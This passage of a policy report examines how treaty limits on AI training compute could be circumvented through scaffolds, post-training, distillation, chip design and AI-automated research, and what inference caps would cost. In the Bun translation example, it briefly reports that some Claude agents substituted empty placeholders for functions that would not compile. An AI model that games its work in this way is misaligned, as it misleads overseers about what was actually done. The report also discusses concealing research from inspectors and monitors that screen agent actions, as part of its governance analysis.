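These comparisons measure accuracy at equal compute, but a team can also finish a large job much sooner. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from about 535,000 lines of code in another language into Rust. Over 11 days in May 2026, one engineer supervised about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude running at once. In most workflows, one copy wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in it and another applied the corrections.

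The work cost about $165,000 at public prices, and the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. Some agents disrupted each other's work by running commands that affected shared files, and some substituted empty placeholders for functions that wouldn't compile. Sumner solved both problems by changing the instructions. The finished translation still introduced 19 known faults, which the Bun team later fixed.

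Sumner's account, published in July, is a self-report. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. Nobody tried the same job with a single agent or a simpler scaffold, so there is no way to tell how much the orchestration added. The software developer Willison (2026) found signs of the Rust version in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which supports the claim that the company has put the Rust version into use. The job also suited a team unusually well, because it divided into 1,448 files and a large test suite could check the result.

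### What a compute limit would catch

FLOP limits do not restrict the design of scaffolds. *A Narrow Path* requires a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, which might cover scaffolds if the treaty counted software outside the model as a modification. But a scaffold is ordinary code that anyone can write or copy, so such a rule would be very hard to enforce.

An inference limit covers running a scaffold, but the published caps are far too high to affect a project like Bun's. The translation used about 6.6 billion tokens of new input and output. If the model has a trillion active parameters, a deliberately high guess, and uses 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, the work took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or an average of 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s over the 11 days. This estimate leaves out the compute used to relate new tokens to the cached text, but the true average would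 have to be about 700 times higher to reach the 10^19 FLOP/s maximum in *A Narrow Path*.

A lower cap would restrict such projects, but developers could respond with more efficient scaffolds. Astra's better scaffold used fewer tokens, and each similar improvement would let developers do more within the same cap.

Scaffolds can also combine models that are each below a training limit. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm note written while California was considering SB 1047, describes a system of six open models that together beat GPT-4o on an automated test of answer quality. Harned thought it unclear how compute thresholds would treat such a system. MIRI's draft limits individual training runs, so it would probably allow it. But success on a single test is weak evidence that combining models can replace a much larger training run.

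Supporters of a training-only limit can reply that negotiators could set the threshold low enough to leave a margin for better scaffolds. Davidson and colleagues suggested a similar "safety buffer" for evaluations, so that developers would take precautions before a model's measured abilities became dangerous. Liu and Han's results support this reply, because the margin may not need to grow with every new scaffold if good scaffolds mostly perform alike.

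People discover some of these gains only after a model's release. OpenAI designed its two settings itself, but learned how much they mattered on ARC-AGI-3 only when Sol was already in use. Davidson and colleagues also noted that larger models often benefit more from such additions, so a margin based on today's models could be too small for later ones. Caparelli Piochi proposes testing models for dangerous capabilities at the largest inference budget available to users. This would catch some gains before release, but only those possible with scaffolds that exist at the time. If a later scaffold made a model dangerous, a company that ran the model on its own servers could restrict access, but nobody could recall the copies of an open-weight model. Lowering the training threshold would affect only models trained afterwards.

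## What would developers do if only pretraining were capped?

If a treaty limited pretraining to 10^24 FLOP and did not count compute used afterward, a developer with 10^26 FLOP could use at least 99% of it without restriction. After pretraining the 30-billion-parameter example model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the developer could still generate and train on about 410 trillion rollout tokens, more than 80 times the number of tokens used in pretraining.

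Developers have had little reason to use far more compute on post-training and inference than on pretraining, because they could pretrain a bigger model instead. A pretraining-only limit would give them a reason. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) studied how to verify a limit on pretraining, but expected substantial danger to come from post-training or inference on existing models.

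### Legal uses of the remaining compute

The simplest choice is more reinforcement learning. Matching R1-Zero's ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining would take about 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and the developer has almost 3,000 times that much. Returns to reinforcement learning appear to diminish, but a model may still improve with more training after its scores level off. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a model whose scores had apparently stopped rising, but whose accuracy on a lenient measure rose from 30% to 41% after 2,000 more steps.

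Problems that the model never solves are a harder obstacle, because they give the training software nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a way around this. The researchers sampled many attempts to find problems at the edge of the model's ability, then added a teacher's guidance on a few of them. Some attempts then began to succeed, which gave reinforcement learning successes to reinforce. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts improved more consistently than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

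A developer can also post-train in rounds, using each version of the model to produce examples for the next. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), researchers had each version of a model attempt planning tasks, then fine-tuned the next version on the successes of all the versions so far. Later versions found much longer plans than the original model could. The method needs some way to tell good answers from bad ones, and it can't teach anything about a task that every version fails.

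Developers could also use the compute to produce better pretraining data. Ord suggests having a reasoning model write large numbers of proofs and programs, then testing them and adding the best to the next base model's training data. He cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to generate training data for o3. An existing model with 100 billion active parameters could write 5 trillion tokens, enough to pretrain the example model, using 10^24 FLOP. Writing ten versions of everything and keeping the best would take 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the budget. But the new model would still learn from only 5 trillion tokens, so any gain would have to come from their quality. Outside mathematics and programming, the developer would have no reliable way to choose the best version.

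Distillation from a stronger model can pass on skills that ordinary text rarely demonstrates. To train a 32-billion-parameter model, *SAGE-32B* (2026) collected 5 million records of a larger DeepSeek model carrying out tasks on computers and websites. For each correct command to a tool, it added three faulty ones, such as a flight booking for a date in the past, so the smaller model would learn to recognise mistakes. A model that only copies its teacher has no obvious way to surpass it, so distillation alone would probably let a developer approach the best models that existed when the treaty began, but not go far beyond them.

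### Iterated distillation and amplification

A model might get further if its teacher were the same model with more time to think. Ord describes this procedure, known as iterated distillation and amplification, which has three steps:

1. Amplify the model by giving it much more inference compute, so that it produces better answers than it normally would.
2. Distil those answers by training the model, or a new one, to give them directly, without the extra inference.
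3. Repeat the process with the improved model, whose amplified answers should now be better still.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. It started as a network with random weights. The network took in a board position, predicted which move a skilled player would choose and estimated who was winning. In the amplification step, tree search called the network thousands of times to look many moves ahead. Two amplified copies played 25,000 games against each other. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the results of the games. Its better predictions made the next search stronger.

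A pretraining-only limit would have counted none of the compute used to train AlphaGo Zero, which had no pretraining stage and used no human games. According to Ord, it took 36 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games. By then the network played at a professional level even without search.

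Ord argues that language models could follow the same path. A developer could start with a model like GPT-4o, have it reason at length as o1 does, and train it to give equally good answers without the reasoning. Each round might take much less time than a new pretraining run. A company could also complete many rounds without releasing a model, and oversight under the EU's AI Act starts only when a model goes on the market.

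A shortage of compute would be unlikely to stop the developer in the example from repeating the process many times. Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model reasons for 100,000 tokens on each of a million problems and then learns to give each answer in 1,000 tokens. One round takes about 6.2 × 10^21 FLOP, of which 97% is inference, so the remaining budget would be enough for about 16,000 rounds.

Other obstacles might limit the method. Ord warns that it could plateau quickly on language models, need a larger model at each step or take years of engineering. It might also work only in areas such as mathematics and coding. When he wrote in October 2025, no company was known to have used it successfully on language models, which he thought was a reason for caution. But companies could also scale up pretraining then, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what they would do under a cap.

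### Evidence from language models

Experiments with language models support parts of the procedure. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) tested a form of amplification in which a model repeatedly summarizes its earlier work and uses the summary to improve its answer. This raised scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition by 11% compared with one long chain of reasoning. Training the model to work this way added about 5%. But the training taught the model to use the extra inference better rather than to do without it, so the experiment did not complete a round of distillation.

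The planning experiment came closer to the full cycle because each version learned from the successes of earlier ones. But its amplification step only discarded failures, which is easy for planning tasks because software can check whether a plan works.

Gains from amplification can also level off quickly. *From Harm to Help* (2025) had models of three sizes revise their answers to engineering questions, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from 51.0 to 53.3 and levelled off after two or three revisions. The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 40.0 to 41.4 after one revision, then fell to 39.2 by the third. The smallest model's score barely changed. If extra inference doesn't produce better answers, there is no improvement to distill. On AIME 2025, however, revision helped consistently, and helped larger models more.

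Cheaper inference makes iterated distillation easier to attempt. Ruiloba Portilla finds that developers increasingly train smaller models on more data than would make the best use of training compute, because the finished models are then cheaper to run. Model size relative to the training-optimal size has halved about every 15 months. He concludes that the preconditions for iterated distillation are in place, but that public data can't show whether any company is using it.

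Falling prices alone would not let a developer with a fixed number of FLOP do more post-training, but a smaller model would, because each token takes fewer operations. A developer could pretrain a model with 15 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens instead of one with 30 billion on 5 trillion, stay within the same cap and get twice as many rollouts from the rest of its budget. A pretraining-only limit would therefore push developers further towards small models with long post-training. There is a limit to how small these models could usefully be, however. Ruiloba Portilla cites research by Huang and colleagues in which models below a certain size could not learn rare and complex tasks from any amount of data.

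### Where does pretraining end?

A developer might be able to continue pretraining past the cap by calling it fine-tuning. Late pretraining and much fine-tuning use the same next-token training, and nothing in the computation marks where one ends and the other begins. A treaty would have to define the boundary, and each obvious definition leaves a legal way around the cap.

| Possible definition of pretraining | What a developer could do instead |
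|---|---|
| Training up to the point where the developer saves a base model | Save the base model early and continue |
| Training on general text | Switch to selected or synthetic text sooner |
| Training to predict the next token | Reward the model for correct predictions and classify this as reinforcement learning |
| Training that starts from random weights | Start from an existing open-weight model |

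A developer could use distillation to move a large amount of compute from pretraining to post-training. It could pretrain a model with 300 billion active parameters on just 500 billion tokens, which takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP. It could then have an existing model of the same size write 41 trillion tokens and train the new model on them. Generating these tokens and training on them would use the remaining 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, about three quarters of it for training. In substance this would be a pretraining run that used more than 70 times the limit, but the developer could call the second stage fine-tuning on a teacher's outputs.

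Iterated distillation raises the same difficulty. Ord notes that the improved model could be either a new model or the old one with further fine-tuning. A pretraining cap would probably cover training a new model but not fine-tuning the old one, even if the two models ended up equally capable.

Inspectors could probably reject the most blatant cases of pretraining labeled as post-training. But developers already use midtraining stages that fit neither category neatly, so two honest inspectors could disagree about an ordinary run. MIRI's draft sets a lower cap on post-training than on pretraining, so under it a developer would instead gain by making reinforcement learning part of its original training run.

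### Nvidia's chips for China

Companies can lawfully design products around whatever quantity a rule measures, as navies did when treaties limited the size of warships and as Nvidia did under American export rules. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, Nvidia created the A800 and H800 by slowing the links between its chips and reducing some of their processing performance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market*. DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months. New rules in October 2023 banned both chips, which had been on sale for at most 11 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* (2023).

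The new rules used a measure called total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. TMTPost reports that data-centre chips scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. An H100 scores about 16,000. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores 2,368. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* cites a reseller's listing for the H20's speed and its 96 gigabytes of memory, which the chip can read at 4 terabytes per second.

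The rules didn't restrict memory speed, and the H20's is high. The later H200 reads memory only a fifth faster than the H20, at 4.8 terabytes per second according to Nvidia. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that the H200 has more than six times the H20's processing power.

Memory speed matters for inference because a chip has to read all of a model's active weights to generate a token. At 16 bits each, the example model's 30 billion parameters take up 60 gigabytes, which an H20 reads in 15 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes only 0.4 milliseconds, so a slow processor slows a single answer only slightly. Processor speed matters more when a service handles many users at once, because the chip can read the weights once for all of them. It matters most in pretraining, where the chip processes very large numbers of tokens together.

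*The H20 Problem*, published by the Institute for Progress (IFP) in April 2025, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the H20 is about 20% faster than the H100 at inference. IFP, which was campaigning to stop H20 exports, argued that the export rules dated from a time when inference mattered little in AI development, and that Chinese companies could now use H20s for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. In *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, Leicht replies that a country with only H20s still can't build a competitive frontier model, so the rules worked. The two positions are compatible if H20s mainly help developers improve and run models they have already pretrained. The main gap in a pretraining-only limit is that it would also let developers do this.

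The United States began requiring export licences for Nvidia's H20 chips in April 2025. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of them that quarter (Nvidia, 2025). The government granted some licences that summer, but they produced only about $60 million in revenue, according to Nvidia's next annual report. In January 2026, the government began considering H200 exports case by case (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). China restricted H200 imports, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

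The US government took a year to close the first gap and another 18 months to close the second, even though it could change the rules on its own. Parties to a treaty would have to agree on each amendment, including any party that benefited from the gap.

### Would a capped base model limit everything else?

Supporters of a pretraining-only limit can reply that none of these strategies would achieve much with a weak base model. In the chess experiments described earlier, models with better pretraining remained stronger however much reinforcement learning followed. Ruiloba Portilla also found that models with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget. But in the highest published estimates, post-training accounts for around half of a model's training compute or somewhat more, so neither finding shows what happens when a developer uses 99% of its compute after pretraining.

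Reinforcement learning may also depend on abilities that the base model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the original model solved all 29 at least once. The training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. This was a small test with easy problems, so it is weak evidence of what a very large run could do.

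*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the trained model solves a problem that the base model could not solve even with unlimited attempts. Language models normally give every possible answer some tiny probability, so hardly any ability could meet this standard. In practice, a base model's limits depend on how many attempts the developer has the compute to make. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, the developer in the example could make a million attempts at each of about 165,000 problems. If software can check the answers, even very rare successes could become training data. For work without such checks, a weak base model would be a much greater handicap.

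The reply also holds only if the base model stays weak. A 10^24 FLOP cap limits pretraining compute but not the number of parameters, so a developer could build a very large model, pretrain it briefly and give it most of its knowledge in later training. If the treaty classifies that later training as post-training, the base model's weakness hardly matters. The argument for capping only pretraining therefore depends on a definition of pretraining that developers can't work around, and none of the obvious definitions qualifies.

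## Is inference a form of AI development when AI systems do AI research?

A treaty that counted every stage of training would not need to define where pretraining ends, but it still would not count the inference compute that AI agents use to do research. If those agents find a better training algorithm, a developer can train a stronger model with the same number of FLOP and stay within the limit. In that case inference is a form of AI development, even though it changes no weights.

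Human researchers improve algorithms too, so any fixed compute limit becomes less effective over time, but AI agents could speed this up. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Using the lowest estimate and a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the table shows how much compute a developer would need with today's methods to match a model trained at the limit in later years.

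| Years after the limit begins | Algorithms improve threefold a year | AI agents double that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 FLOP | 9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 7 × 10^26 FLOP |

After three years at the doubled pace, the lowest ban threshold in the published drafts would allow almost as much capability as the highest threshold, 10^27 FLOP, allows today.

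Agents have to test their ideas for improving algorithms, which often means training models, so a training limit slows them down. But MIRI's draft requires no approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP, which is enough to train a one-billion-parameter model on about 1.6 trillion tokens. Agents could run many experiments of that size. They could also improve scaffolds, or the software that runs models, without training anything.

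### Barnett's conditional case for monitoring inference

Barnett, who works at MIRI and co-wrote its draft treaty, would leave inference alone as long as no "catastrophically dangerous" model exists. If developers train one, he thinks governments will have to monitor inference, either by detecting forbidden work such as AI research or by checking that chips run only approved models.

Barnett expects this to be much harder than restricting training. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so inspectors would have to find and monitor clusters that small. Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because a state can't prove to its rivals that it has destroyed every copy. Ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Barnett concludes that it would be far easier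 never to train such a model.

That advice is useful only if no such model exists yet, and Barnett's definition makes this hard to judge. In one place he includes any model that can "substantially aid" the development of a dangerous successor, but elsewhere he includes only models that can automate AI research well enough to lead to one. The best models of late 2026 may meet the first test but not the second.

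### How much AI research AI already does

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which published an index of AI's part in its research in September 2026. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and none of the work reached AL5.

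Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records such as Slack messages and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation, so Anthropic used its own product to assess that product's work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk in this self-assessment and the lack of a standard method. The rise is large enough that it probably reflects a real change, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

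By its own assessment, OpenAI is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher, which it wants to have by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

A share of tasks doesn't show how much faster research is going. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated the speedup in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff examined Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which means the extra progress came from something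 a training cap doesn't count.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The benchmark evidence for a doubling is less clear, because scores for Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as before, but the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusion.

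Anthropic had been more cautious. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. The two organisations therefore disagree less than their public statements suggest. After METR's report, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of the report's conclusions matched his own, and promised a company analysis in the following weeks (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

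### Assistance, autonomy and feedback

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains in their own productivity. Those using its most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. These estimates may be much too high, but they could be accurate even if research as a whole only doubled in speed. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes half as long (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.5). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint as Claude wrote more code.

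Results for agents working alone are less impressive. In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen answers no, based on early results from a test called InnovationEval. McCandlish, quoted by ETV Bharat, says METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

This is compatible with a doubled pace of progress, because METR attributes the acceleration mainly to AI assisting people. Assistance is enough to cause a problem for a training limit, because an algorithm that a person and an agent find together lowers the compute needed for a model as much as one an agent finds alone.

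Autonomy matters more for whether progress could become self-sustaining. A doubling of research speed is not enough by itself. Each improvement in the models would have to speed up research enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times. It was also studying a company that could train models as large as it could afford. Under a treaty that banned large runs, experiments might become the bottleneck.

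Better data would help to settle this, since almost all the evidence comes from what companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital, because benchmarks may not reflect how much AI contributes in practice. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme feedback loop may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

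### Why purpose matters more than amount

A cap on the total amount of inference is a poor way to restrain automated research. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Suppose each generates 50 tokens a second using a model with one trillion active parameters, the same deliberately high guess as in the Bun example. Generating that text would take about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s (30,000 × 50 × 2 × 10^12). That is less than a third of the maximum speed in *A Narrow Path* and 3% of the cap in *Keep the Future Human*.

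Negotiators could set a lower cap, but it would also affect ordinary services. The example chatbot at the start of this report runs at about 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s. A cap low enough to stop Anthropic's agents would also stop a chatbot service about four times as busy as that one.

Inference used for AI research can produce better training algorithms, which improve every later model and which other developers can easily copy, whereas answering a customer's question has no effect on what the next model can do. A limit on inference for AI research would therefore target the activity that weakens the training limit, while leaving most users alone. The amount of research inference would still matter, since more agents can try more ideas, and a treaty might allow a small quota for safety research.

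### Telling AI research from ordinary programming

Much of AI research is programming, and the code often doesn't show what it is for. A faster method of multiplying matrices could speed up weather forecasting or model training. Translating Bun into Rust was ordinary software engineering, but it also improved a tool that AI researchers use, because Anthropic's coding agent runs on Bun. A definition of AI research broad enough to cover that project would also cover much of the software industry, while one limited to training algorithms would miss many improvements in scaffolds and efficiency.

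A developer that wanted to hide its research could also divide it into tasks that would each look harmless on their own. One agent could write a data-processing program, another could speed up a numerical routine and a third could analyse a table of results.

Anthropic could classify its own work because it had access to its internal messages and no incentive to conceal anything. A foreign inspector would need similar access at every company and government laboratory. Even Anthropic had trouble separating safety research from capability research. It estimated that 6% of its research compute went to safety in a sample week in July, but it counted compute that advanced both equally as capability work (The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). A treaty that allowed safety research would need a way to classify such work, and developers would have an interest in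 calling it safety research.

The volume of work to check is probably a smaller problem. Software at Anthropic screens every action the company's AI agents take, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. But that software is designed to catch dangerous actions, which the company wants to stop. Treaty inspectors would be looking for normal-looking work that the company wants to continue, so they would need ways to check workloads that are reliable even if the company tries to evade them.

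Two simpler rules would avoid some of this. A treaty could limit all internal inference at companies that train frontier models, whatever its purpose, but those companies could move research to contractors. Or it could follow Barnett's second option and allow only approved models on monitored chips. Inspectors would not need to read anyone's work, but the models that are good at AI research are also good at programming in general, so withholding approval would take the best coding tools away from everyone.

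### Banning the research itself

MIRI's draft treaty addresses this more directly by prohibiting research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine the treaty's verification, whether people or machines do it. Scher and colleagues would enforce the ban partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Barnett thinks this could work because relatively few people can advance the frontier, so other states might notice if a government recruited them into a secret programme.

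A ban of this kind covers discoveries made by humans, which an inference limit would miss. Defining AI research is a problem for both, but inspectors can ask human researchers what a project is for, and researchers who know its purpose can report it. Inspectors lose much of this advantage when agents do the work. One engineer supervised up to 64 copies of Claude in the Bun project, so a secret research programme might involve very few people who could report it. Barnett accepts that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective if AI could automate the research.

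The research ban and a limit on what inference may be used for therefore work best together. If only inference were limited, a company could lawfully have human employees finish research that its agents had started. The ban would prohibit that research no matter who does it, but enforcing it against agents requires control over inference. Otherwise, enforcement would depend on reports from people involved in the research, and automated research no longer needs those people.

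### The 2026 proposals to pace AI development

Concern about automated research led to two prominent appeals in 2026. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, the letter calls for US support for an international effort to create tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination on pace across the industry and cooperation between countries.

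The letter's signatories want to pace automated AI development, which consists largely of inference, so a treaty that capped only training would give them little control over it. The letter's central request doesn't mention training or inference compute, however, and none of Amodei's three steps is itself a compute limit.

Governments and companies disagreed about who should pace AI. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, while the heads of OpenAI and Nvidia argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own.

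Pacing, as IFP describes it, could involve identifying which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. Developers that passed a threshold would get incentives to move compute and staff to safer work, including inference for customers and new applications. This would limit compute by purpose, with ordinary inference as the preferred use. IFP proposes incentives, but a treaty would need obligations that states could check.

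Anthropic's index is one candidate for such a threshold, and Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers coordinate on pacing. But a company could lower the share of work that AI leads, without slowing its research, by having employees give more frequent instructions. A share also doesn't measure the amount of research, so a company that doubled both its human and its automated research would report the same percentage.

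## What would it cost to cap inference?

A general inference cap could affect anyone who uses a chatbot, and it would restrict the services AI companies earn their money from. A ban on using AI for one purpose, such as AI research, would not affect how most people use AI. How disruptive a general cap would be depends mostly on what it measures. One published cap would restrict few services, while a freeze on computing capacity would immediately worsen an existing shortage.

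### Where the compute goes

The leading developers seem to spend at least as much on compute for research and development as on compute for customers. The best evidence comes from the costs Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 prospectus for its stock market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of the year, and free access at most another 7%. Training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude took at least 66%. These figures are bounds because the prospectus doesn't give the split directly.

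OpenAI hasn't published comparable accounts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) concludes from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, while another Epoch AI analysis uses a 40% share for inference. The totals for OpenAI, and for Anthropic in 2025, come from press reports collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

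| Company and period | Compute spending | Share spent on serving users | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | About 26% | Press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | 40–50% | Press reports and Epoch AI's estimates |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | About 40% | Press reports, partly based on company projections |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | At most 34%, including free users | Company prospectus |

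The press figures are only approximate. Anthropic's prospectus puts its 2025 compute spending at $7.3 billion, about 7% above the reported total.

Final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, take a much smaller share. Epoch AI estimates that they accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024, or about 7% of all its compute spending. The rest of the research compute spending went on experiments, synthetic data and models that OpenAI never released. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 22.6% and 12.3% of research compute spending. These estimates have wide margins of error, and they measure spending, not operations. Final runs usually use more of a chip's capacity than experiments do, so their share of FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending.

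Company accounts also don't separate training from inference. Rollouts, synthetic data and the agents that help Anthropic's researchers are all inference, but companies count them as research spending. Inference therefore uses a larger share of compute than the table shows, though nobody outside the companies knows how much larger. A cap on all inference would restrict some of the companies' research as well as their service to customers.

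### Revenue, users and benefits

OpenAI says its products reach more than one billion people a week and more than two million businesses, according to The Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026). Its revenue is less certain. An unnamed source put it at $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Media reports had put annualised revenue at about $70 billion, but the Financial Times later saw investor documents that put it close to $50 billion at the end of September. One explanation, from an unnamed source in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026), is that the higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other companies.

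Anthropic's prospectus gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier, and the company reported about $17 billion for the third quarter. These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue when a cloud company sells access to Claude. OpenAI used to count only 20% of Microsoft's sales of its models, and since April 2026 it has received no share of them.

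Large organisations are spending much more with Anthropic than they did a year ago. More than 11,900 customers each brought the company at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 the year before, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that about 250 organisations spend $10 million or more. These figures cover Anthropic's biggest customers, so they are weak evidence of how much an ordinary firm depends on AI.

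Revenue is also a poor measure of what users gain. It leaves out most of the value to people who use a chatbot for free, and it can fall when a service improves. Anthropic says a task costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, partly because the price is lower. A customer who bought the same amount of work would get the same benefit, but Anthropic would receive less revenue.

Revenue can also overstate the benefit, because companies may pay for tools that don't save them time. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them faster. Those tools are now well out of date. The more recent Bun translation suggests that AI can save time, but the amount saved is the engineer's own estimate. Anthropic's staff likewise reported much larger gains than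 METR found in the company's overall progress.

None of this gives a reliable value for each unit of inference. For a small cut, the average value matters less than the value of the uses people would give up. If companies raised prices to ration the smaller supply, customers would mostly drop the work least valuable to them, so a 10% cut would probably remove much less than 10% of the total benefit. But people who couldn't afford the higher prices might lose valuable uses.

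### Capping the speed of one system

*Keep the Future Human* proposes capping a single system at 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 100,000 H100s. On the earlier assumptions about Anthropic's agents, a system could run about a million of them before it reached that cap. If inspectors treated unconnected conversations as separate systems, hardly any current service would have to change.

The cost would rise if inspectors counted a company's whole service as one system. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and used around half of its compute for inference. At full speed, that half would run at more than eight times the cap. (Epoch AI compares chips by their speed at 8-bit precision, so the 16-bit figure would be somewhat different.)

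A cap on each facility would affect the largest sites. Epoch AI (2026) estimates the capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 data centre at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Under a limit of 100,000 per site, the company would have to leave about 93% of that capacity idle or move the chips to 14 other sites. Customers might notice little after the move, because answering one request takes only a few chips and different sites can serve different people. The company would pay for buildings, power connections and delays. Splitting up the chips would hinder large training runs more than inference, since those runs need many chips working closely together, and supporters of a training limit would presumably welcome that.

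### Freezing total capacity

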